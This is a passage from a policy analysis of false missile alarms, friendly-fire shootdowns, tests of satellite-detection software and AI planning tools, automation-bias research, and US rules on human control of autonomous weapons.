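Podvig is less impressed by the human performance, and the timeline supports him. By the senators' account, every command post already thought the data were false when the duty officer brought in more senior people, supposedly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The false missiles returned, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, keeping them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig argues that procedures built on the assumption that an attack could come at any moment tend to override an operator's doubts. In 1985 testimony, GAO said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

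Some of the repairs automated a check that people had made. NORAD added software to confirm that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and an alarm for its own staff whenever a message reported missiles. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data before alerting bombers. Nobody could be completely sure the chip was to blame, because it did not fail again in later tests.

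Sources disagree about the date of the most famous detail of these alarms, a 3 a.m. call to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 missiles, called again to say there were 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the warning, a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places the call in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at 2:25 a.m. and one display showed 2,020 missiles.

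### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, according to Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused it.

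In interviews years later, Petrov said he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he knew well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Ground radar, which Physics Today calls more reliable, showed nothing unusual, but it could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after the satellites did, so Petrov had to make his first report without it. He later put the odds that he was right at about even.

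Accounts of Petrov's decision conflict on several points. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* attributes it to a "gut feeling" and says he went against protocol, while others stress his technical reasons. There is no public Soviet inquiry comparable to the senators' report, so most of the details come from interviews with Petrov and from his commander's memoirs. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war, because that depends on whether Soviet leaders were ready to launch on a satellite warning alone. Some historians argue that Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. In any case, his superiors could have waited for the radars.

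Petrov's best-known argument also applies only to an enemy that would attack on a large scale. He assumed that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, which was reasonable in 1983. But a North Korean attack might involve five, and the first version of Golden Dome is meant to stop small attacks like that. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did could dismiss a real attack, though Petrov's distrust of a new and unfinished sensor would still be useful.

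### Weapons that fired

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications to check with other units.

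The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry said Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to one detailed account, nobody ordered that shot; an officer told the crew to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired.

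The supervisors were present and had the authority to stop the Tornado shot, but they had no independent evidence about the target against which to check the software's classification. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the system.

The error rate depends heavily on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 missions. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft were two of the 11 real objects in these incidents, or 18%. The rates differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, which is the base-rate problem again.

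In the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655, by contrast, the machine had the right data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

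The Navy's investigators found that the captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. They thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what the screens showed. The display gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to work that out by comparing successive numbers during a battle. One operator had left his equipment trained on the airport after the airliner had gone, and it probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

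Later analysts identified a change in track numbers as another likely cause. The network of ships had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received data about the American aircraft. The captain of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, looked at the same airliner on his own screens and judged that it was not a threat. A different crew on the Vincennes could therefore have avoided the mistake with the same data.

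Expecting an attack also contributed to a disaster on the night Iran fired missiles at Al Asad in January 2020. The American warning crew had expected the strike and correctly identified it within moments. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit expecting the American reply mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a hostile target and shot it down, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators said the crew had not realigned its launcher after moving it, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees, and had fired without permission.

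### Errors since 2022

No false warning of a nuclear attack as serious as those of 1979 and 1980 has become public since 2022, though governments might not disclose one. Smaller errors by sensors and crews have continued. In November 2022, Japan announced that a North Korean missile had flown over the country, then corrected the announcement. In April 2023, it told people in Hokkaido to take shelter from a missile that might land nearby, and withdrew the warning about 20 minutes later. Officials said radar had lost the object soon after detecting it, so the predicted impact was based on very little data.

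NORAD's commander admitted in February 2023 that his sensors had missed earlier Chinese balloons over the United States. After another balloon drew public attention that winter, NORAD adjusted its radar filters to show smaller and slower objects. American fighters shot down three more objects within three days. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons owned by companies, hobbyists or researchers. Adjusting filters to miss fewer objects usually produces more false alarms, and in this case pilots fired missiles at the additional objects detected.

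In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an enemy missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. Gettysburg carried a much newer version of the Aegis system than Vincennes had in 1988, and its crew had been facing real missile and drone attacks.

### What such a record can prove

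The nuclear alarms are good evidence against acting automatically on one computer's output. Test data or a broken chip could have started a war if American weapons had responded directly to NORAD's messages. The alarms are weaker evidence that only a person could have caught the errors. In 1979 and 1980 the decisive check was comparing the display with the sensors, which a program can do. Knowing where Khrushchev was, or doubting that an enemy would attack with five missiles, is much harder to automate, but these are the least well documented parts of the record.

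Time may explain much of the difference between the nuclear alarms and the shootdowns. In November 1979, staff noticed anomalies within a minute but needed six to eight minutes to establish that the alarm was false. In the earlier example of a missile that burns for 180 seconds, an interceptor 500 km away has to launch within 55 seconds of the missile. Yet the crews that fired by mistake were also in or near combat, and some believed they were about to be hit. There are too few cases to tell how much of their error came from the lack of time and how much from the danger.

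The number of harmless outcomes offers only limited reassurance. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officials, and none to the final stage, which brings in the president. (GAO lists 6 June as a fifth, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level.) If each of the 147 had carried an independent 2% chance that staff would wrongly take it to the final stage, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no such error. The count therefore makes an error rate above 2% unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, which at 98 conferences a year would mean about one mistaken call to the president a year.

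Counting more cases would allow a firmer estimate, but the current totals of warnings and dismissals are not public. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep records of false messages caused by its own equipment, although its staff thought these occurred two or three times a year. The public cases are also a biased sample, because a false alarm that frightened a national security adviser is more likely to enter the archives than one that an operator quickly dismissed, or a real launch that nobody noticed.

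According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, argues that they could have gone differently if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. He also thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault. After the first alarm, Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors" before they spread dangerously. The next series of alarms began less than seven months later.

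All the nuclear alarms involved older technology, and newer software could make it easier or harder for people to check an alarm. In 1980 an officer could telephone NORAD and learn that the sensors had detected nothing. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a number. The call might not have helped if the people at NORAD had not known how the system reached its assessment.

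## Controlled tests of the algorithms and of the people who supervise them

Researchers have mostly tested the software and the people who supervise it separately. Neural networks find more than 90% of the satellites in some published sets of telescope images, as long as the images resemble those used in training. People who work with a fairly reliable machine often follow it when it is wrong, although training may reduce this. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software and people together and reported large gains in speed. It has published much less about errors, and its trials covered planning military operations, not missile warning.

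### Finding satellites in telescope images

Tests of detection software usually report two numbers. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The F1 score combines them, and is close to 1 only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Feature-Based Satellite Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fletcher et al., 2019) introduced SatNet, a collection of labelled telescope images used to train the kind of network that finds cars and people in photographs. In 2020 the European Space Agency and the University of Adelaide ran SpotGEO, a public contest on a similar task. They supplied 6,400 sequences of five images each, and entrants had to mark every object in or near geostationary orbit. The winner's F1 score was about 0.95. Clouds and stars can hide a faint object in some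 of the five images, but software can often infer its position because the object moves in a nearly straight line.

The SpotGEO score is six years old, and newer studies use different images and tasks, so their scores don't show how much the technology has improved. Much of the recent work comes from astronomers, who want to find satellites because their bright trails spoil pictures of the sky. *7DT Insight* (2026) describes a network that looks for trails by measuring how similar two images are. On 270 test images, it had a recall of 92%, a precision of 94% and an F1 score of 0.93.

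These scores imply that about 58 of the test images contained a trail, and the network missed about five and raised about three false alarms. With so few trails, the true recall could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 5% if only one image in 1,000 had a trail.

*Artificial Satellite Trails Detection Using U-Net Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a more realistic test. The researchers trained their network on simulated trails added to clean images, then tested it on 714 real images from one week in December 2024. They cut these into 14,280 pieces, about one in 12 of which contained a trail. Using a whole week of observations gave them less opportunity to select easy images, and the low share of trails is closer to what a sensor records in service. Their telescopes are only 30 cm across, which makes faint trails harder to find.

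### Changes of behaviour and pursuit

Detecting a satellite is easier than noticing that it has started to behave differently. In 2024 the ARCLab research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition on this problem. Entrants received the positions of geostationary satellites at two-hour intervals over six months. Their software had to mark when each satellite began to drift, stopped drifting or changed the way it held its position, and to identify the type of engine it used. The organisers scored entries with F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall:

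F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Software with 90% recall and 60% precision would score 0.82, and swapping those two figures would lower the score to 0.64. Favoring recall suits a screening tool, because an analyst can dismiss a false report but may never learn about a missed event.

The competition was easier than a military analyst's job in two ways. An answer counted as correct if it was within 12 hours of the true time, but a craft closing at 10 metres per second travels 430 km in that time, so a correct answer could come after the craft had reached its target. The software also had the full six months of data, so it could use what a satellite did after a change to work out when the change had happened. An analyst on duty has only the data up to the present. ARCLab's 2025 competition was about predicting the density of the upper atmosphere, so it provides no newer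 score for comparison.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a test of pursuit and evasion around Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbital physics. Programs steer one spacecraft towards another that tries to get away, and earn points for getting close, matching its speed and saving time and fuel. *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (Rodriguez-Fernandez et al., 2024) describes an entry that came second using GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The program received the positions and velocities as text and returned a direction of thrust.

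This was a surprisingly good result for a model trained on text. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the ranking shows little about what current models can do. A newer model would probably fly better, but the game leaves out most of the difficulties of a real pursuit. It gave the model exact positions for both craft, so the model didn't have to detect anything or cope with sensor errors. The model also didn't have to decide whether the chase was justified.

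Recent tests of tracking software, such as the one by Han and colleagues, mostly use simulations too. In a simulation, researchers know the right answer and can repeat the test thousands of times. But they also choose the formula that produces the errors, and a real sensor can fail in ways nobody thought of, as the radar at Thule did when the Moon rose.

Northrop Grumman's trial on recorded tracks is still the closest thing missile warning has to a public test on real data. The data are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the trial or compare its result with a rival's.

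### Unfamiliar and deceptive inputs

A network can do well on new images from the telescope that supplied its training data and badly on images from another telescope. *Using Deep Learning to Identify Artificial Satellite Trails* (2025) criticizes an earlier network on these grounds because its developers trained and tested it on data from specific telescopes. Such a test shows whether the network has learned what satellites look like in those images, but the network may also have learned the camera's quirks.

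Researchers at Stanford and the European Space Agency built a dataset called SPEED+ to test how well networks trained on computer-generated pictures work on photographs. When one spacecraft approaches another, its software has to estimate from a single picture how far away the other is and which way it is facing. SPEED+ has about 60,000 generated pictures for training and nearly 10,000 photographs of a model spacecraft in a laboratory for testing. Networks that did well on the generated pictures did much worse on the photographs, although both showed the same spacecraft. Harsh lighting and reflections caused much of the difficulty. Developers can reduce the gap by varying the training pictures or adapting the network to unlabelled photographs, but they need to know roughly what the real conditions will be.

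An opponent can also alter an object deliberately. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2022) tested printed patterns on real cars, designed to stop a neural network from recognising the cars from above. The patterns made the network much less likely to detect the cars, although a person could still see them easily. How well the patterns worked depended on the weather and lighting.

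A detector's average score is a poor guide to how it will perform against this kind of attack. Suppose it fails on 1% of the vehicles in a test set. If the failures are random, an enemy with 100 launchers can expect the detector to miss one. If the enemy learns what causes the failures and can reproduce that cause on every launcher, the detector could miss them all. A useful test would include a team that tries to fool the software and can change its methods after each attempt. Except for the Kerbal game, in which the other spacecraft tried to escape, the few tests described here had no such opponent.

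### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the best-known experiments on it. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, and the rest had only the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was sometimes wrong.

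When the computer did not report a problem, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong. At that rate, a human supervisor would let through about 65 of a machine's 100 errors, while a second sensor that was right 99% of the time, and whose errors had different causes, would let through about one.

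Professional experience doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a simulator test of airline pilots. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing evidence of a fire that had not been there. Similarly, in the Vincennes disaster, crew members reported that a climbing airliner was descending. In both cases, the operators' own explanations would have given investigators a false account of what the displays had shown.

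A more accurate machine can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that a review of this research by Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still be the better choice, even though the person checking it contributes less. If people caught 70% of the errors of a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 35% of the errors of one that is wrong 1% of the time, switching to the more accurate machine would reduce uncaught errors from 3% to 0.65% of cases.

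People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a cockpit experiment by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Kahn and colleagues also count the Vincennes as an example, because the crew acted against correct data from the ship's Aegis system. That reading is debatable, because the Navy's investigators thought stress had distorted what the crew saw, which is different from seeing a correct answer and rejecting it.

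### From the public to cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports a much larger experiment on national security. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. They varied how competent they said the adviser was.

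How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly more likely to distrust it. People who knew a little trusted it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was described to be. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a one-hour introduction to a new system could make them worse supervisors than no introduction, by moving them from the first group into the second.

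Horowitz and Kahn, with Resnick Samotin, gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to think that military personnel would do this task differently, and the cadets' results cast doubt on that.

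This is encouraging, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions in combat. But the comparison can't show that the training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and earned a small amount of course credit. The members of the public came from nine countries and took the survey about two years or more before the cadets did. Many people first used AI chatbots in those years. Since Horowitz and Kahn found that experience with AI affects how people use it, this gap could explain part of the result.

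The number of cadets also limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. If each person's performance counts as a single success or failure, a difference between groups of this size must be at least about 7 percentage points to stand out from chance. Several answers from each person would allow a more precise comparison. Half the cadets finished the survey in 12 minutes or less, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment therefore shows how future officers treat a machine's advice when they are calm, but not how a missile-warning crew would treat it at the end of a night shift.

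### The Air Force's planning trials

Armed forces have occasionally tested officers and software together. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an early experiment at Fort Leavenworth that compared two teams of eight Army officers, one planning by hand and the other with software. The experimenters had worried that the software would make plans rigid and predictable, but they found no evidence that it did. With only one team using each method, they couldn't separate the effect of the software from other differences between the teams.

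In 2025 the US Air Force began a larger series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and military programmers build AI tools within about two weeks. The tools are then used in simulated combat in Las Vegas by battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons. In May 2026 a follow-up called MASH combined the three tasks from the 2025 trials.

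| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against a target or other object | Seven times faster with the tools | Similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a known target | Ten options in 8 seconds; people gave three in 16 minutes | Similar to people's; one company's options about 70% valid |
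| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a full plan | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool 3% invalid; people 52% invalid |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | None published |

In the first trial, staff worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the tools let staff address twice as many problems and produce three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because staff always used the tools second. Having half the staff use the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

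Officials have given different figures for how much faster the machines were than people in the second trial. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that they were 400 times faster, using numbers from a general on the team running the trials. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said they were 16 times faster. The officials may have measured different things. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, and counting each option separately raises the factor to 400. If the machines were 16 times faster, they would have taken one minute instead of 16, which might include the time people took to read the options.

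The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* calls the software's accuracy "on par" with that of people, but the general, Robert Claude, said some of the machines' plans would not have worked. He gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud. Both statements could be true if the people made as many mistakes. But a battle manager may notice the machine's mistakes less easily, since a plan with the wrong sensor for the weather looks much like a good one.

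A person could not check every option the tools generated. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and a person working through the problems one after another would have 0.6 seconds for each option. But the tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would look only at the top few. The Air Force has not published the error rate among those few, which matters far more than the overall rate.

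### The 97% figure

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press article, reports that in the third trial 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people wrote. Henley doesn't say how many plans were judged, who judged them or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

Choosing the best of seven tools also inflates the result. If every tool had a true accuracy of 90% and produced 30 plans, the highest of the seven scores would average about 97%. Luck can't explain most of the gap between the winning tool and the people, who scored 48%, but a buyer should expect the tool to score somewhat lower in its next test. The other six tools' scores would help to estimate how much lower.

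The people also worked under unusual difficulties, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data just for the trial, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered some of this material. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reorganised the same material beforehand so that its software could read it.

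The trial shows that software can beat inexperienced staff at quickly combining a large amount of new information, a useful ability in war, but not that it would beat an experienced crew on a familiar task. The information was also complete and correct, apart from the weather, which organisers added by hand. In a real attack, some reports would be missing, late or false.

Writing a plan is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing an order that can be carried out. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, with errors independent of one another, it would get the whole sequence right about two-thirds of the time. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

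He also uses the standard terms for human control unusually. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decision after a computer has prepared, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. Under the more common definition, that person is in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. Readers comparing the trials with official policy could easily misunderstand how much control a person has.

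### Space personnel join the trials

Space Force personnel first served as crew members in MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that six companies and a military team built tools, and that a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. One tool identified what could be done about a target, another matched the target with a weapon or other means, and a third planned the support needed. Each simulation could therefore combine tools from three companies.

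Chaining the tools creates a new risk, because one tool's mistake becomes the next tool's input. If the first tool is wrong about what can be done about a target, the others may produce a good plan for the wrong action. The most useful result would be how often this happened and whether the battle managers noticed. In July 2026 Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed but early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

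The only published measurement comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. His team had also had a week of practice, with the developers sitting behind them. Still, his figure is more informative than the 400-fold one because it covers the whole task. If a machine does four-fifths of a job instantly, the whole job becomes only five times faster, because people still have to do the rest. A faster machine would hardly help, and cutting the remaining time would mean less human checking.

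Another DASH trial followed in the summer, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead researcher, as saying that the mental challenges of battle management are the same in every domain. That is plausible for the job the trials tested, combining a lot of data and setting priorities under time pressure, but it would be a mistake to extend it to all space operations. A crew judging a missile launch has a minute or so and very little data, while an analyst judging an approach in geostationary orbit may have hours but can't observe the other side's intentions.

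The DASH and MASH trials also begin after the decisions that cause the most trouble in missile warning. A battle manager in DASH 2 received a target that had already been identified and had to choose a weapon for it. A tool that found a suitable weapon in eight seconds would have scored well even if the target had been an airliner identified incorrectly.

Unlike the experiments on automation bias, these trials have so far been described publicly only in press releases and interviews. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, so a fuller account should be possible. It would need to include the number of people and decisions, the results for every tool and, most importantly, how often people accepted a wrong recommendation.

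### Testing the person and the machine together

Frost said in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that teams of people and machines will outperform either working alone. The published figures don't test this, because the third trial compared machine-made plans with human-made ones and gave no score for plans people made with a machine's help.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them outside the military. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If the AI's lead in the third DASH trial, 97% to 48%, were typical, adding a person could lower the score.

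Whether a lower score matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a machine proposes 100 plans, 97 of them good, and a reviewer judges each one correctly 90% of the time, the reviewer would on average reject about ten good plans and approve fewer than one bad one. Losing ten good plans does little harm if there are plenty of others. But if each plan were a shot at a real missile, the reviewer would let about ten missiles through to prevent about three mistakes. The same reviewer would be much more useful for screening missile alerts that are nearly all false, because most of the alerts they rejected would be false.

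Rare threats also make people's performance hard to measure. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A laboratory test or exercise in which threats appear every few minutes will therefore make a crew look more alert than it would be in service, where nearly everything is harmless.

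Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they check during normal work. A missile-warning centre could learn a great deal by testing its crews the same way, but few commanders would accept the risk of a false alarm like that of November 1979, which began when a simulated attack reached NORAD's live displays.

Testers could use a separate simulator, but showing that mistakes are very rare takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a crew and its software wrongly confirm fewer than one false alarm in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 false alarms in a row without an error. At ten a day that would take 300 days, and the crew would know throughout that no real missile was coming.

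## Rules on human control and what they cover in space

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but only for weapon systems. It does not cover satellites that only detect and track, or much of the software that ranks threats, because these do not select and engage targets. International law limits when armed forces may attack a satellite, but no treaty has rules specifically for machines that make decisions in orbit. In November 2026, governments agreed to spend two more years discussing autonomous weapons, without promising that the result would be binding.

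### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and rank potential targets and choose when to fire.

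An operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, and not a type of target. A system is semi-autonomous if an officer approves a plan to shoot at ten missiles already in flight, but autonomous if the officer authorises it in advance to shoot at any missile leaving a certain area.

The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, American officials called "appropriate" a flexible term and wrote that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires, by deciding when and where to switch it on. According to Bloomberg, campaigners want the stronger standard of "meaningful human control".

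Other requirements are more concrete. The Pentagon must test these weapons against opponents who adapt. If a weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

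Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, the legal review, the test plans or results, and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Four categories need no such approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons for local defence of occupied bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks
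- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, meaning force without physical impact, against equipment

The second and third categories may be used only against equipment. All four must still meet the directive's general requirements, including testing and legal review. The second category describes how armed forces use Patriot batteries and the Aegis system to stop incoming missiles. The Pentagon's exemption for these systems is understandable, because they protect people who may have only seconds before a missile hits. But Patriot's mistaken shots in 2003 show that defensive systems can make serious errors even under human supervision.

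The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on such a waiver.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons with campaigners in January 2023. So outsiders can't tell whether the review has stopped any weapon, or whether officials have ever needed it.

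Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision made the process clearer without adding major new limits. The revision added a flowchart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviewers. It also added a general exclusion for systems that are not weapons. The earlier list of exclusions, reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, covered unarmed, unmanned platforms but lacked this broader wording. Human Rights Watch considers the revised directive inadequate to address the ethical and legal risks.

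### Four space systems under the directive

The directive hardly mentions space, but its definition of a remotely operated platform includes space platforms. The table applies the directive's wording to the four kinds of system discussed so far and adds jamming as a possible response to an attack.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite that only tracks | No, because it is unarmed | No |
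| Software that ranks threats | Only as part of a weapon system | No, if an operator selects the targets |
| Unarmed satellite that dodges by itself | No | No |
| Satellite that jams an attacker by itself | Yes | No, if the jamming qualifies as non-lethal force |
| Interceptor that fires only at approved targets | Yes | No, unless it also has an automatic mode |
| Interceptor that fires automatically | Yes | Probably |

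The tracking satellite is the simplest case when its data passes through a person before reaching the weapon. The case is less clear if the satellite sends a firing solution straight to an interceptor, as Tournear proposed. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons and the related equipment they need to function. An interceptor that fires using a satellite's data arguably needs that satellite, so reviewers could count the two as one system. If they examined only the interceptor, they would miss errors that begin in the satellite's sensor.

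Threat-ranking software may also count as part of a weapon system or not, depending on how it is used. The directive lists identifying and prioritising targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. If a ranking program is built into an interceptor's fire-control system, its operators are entitled to a clear display and data they can audit. If the same program runs on an analyst's computer and produces a list for someone else to use, it is probably not a weapon system, so those requirements wouldn't apply. The Pentagon's general principles for AI would still apply, but they are much less specific.

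In both cases, an operator's approval counts as selecting the target. The classification doesn't depend on how often the operator rejects the software's choice. A weapon would still be semi-autonomous if its operator followed wrong instructions as often as the students did in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

A satellite that only dodges an attacker applies no force, so the directive doesn't restrict it. If it jams the attacker instead, the directive applies, but the jamming may fall under the exemption for non-lethal force against equipment. Unlike the two exemptions for defensive weapons, this one doesn't require an operator to supervise. If the American weapons in orbit are jammers, as several experts think, the Pentagon might be able to let them choose and jam satellites by themselves without senior review. They would also have to meet its separate policy on non-lethal weapons.

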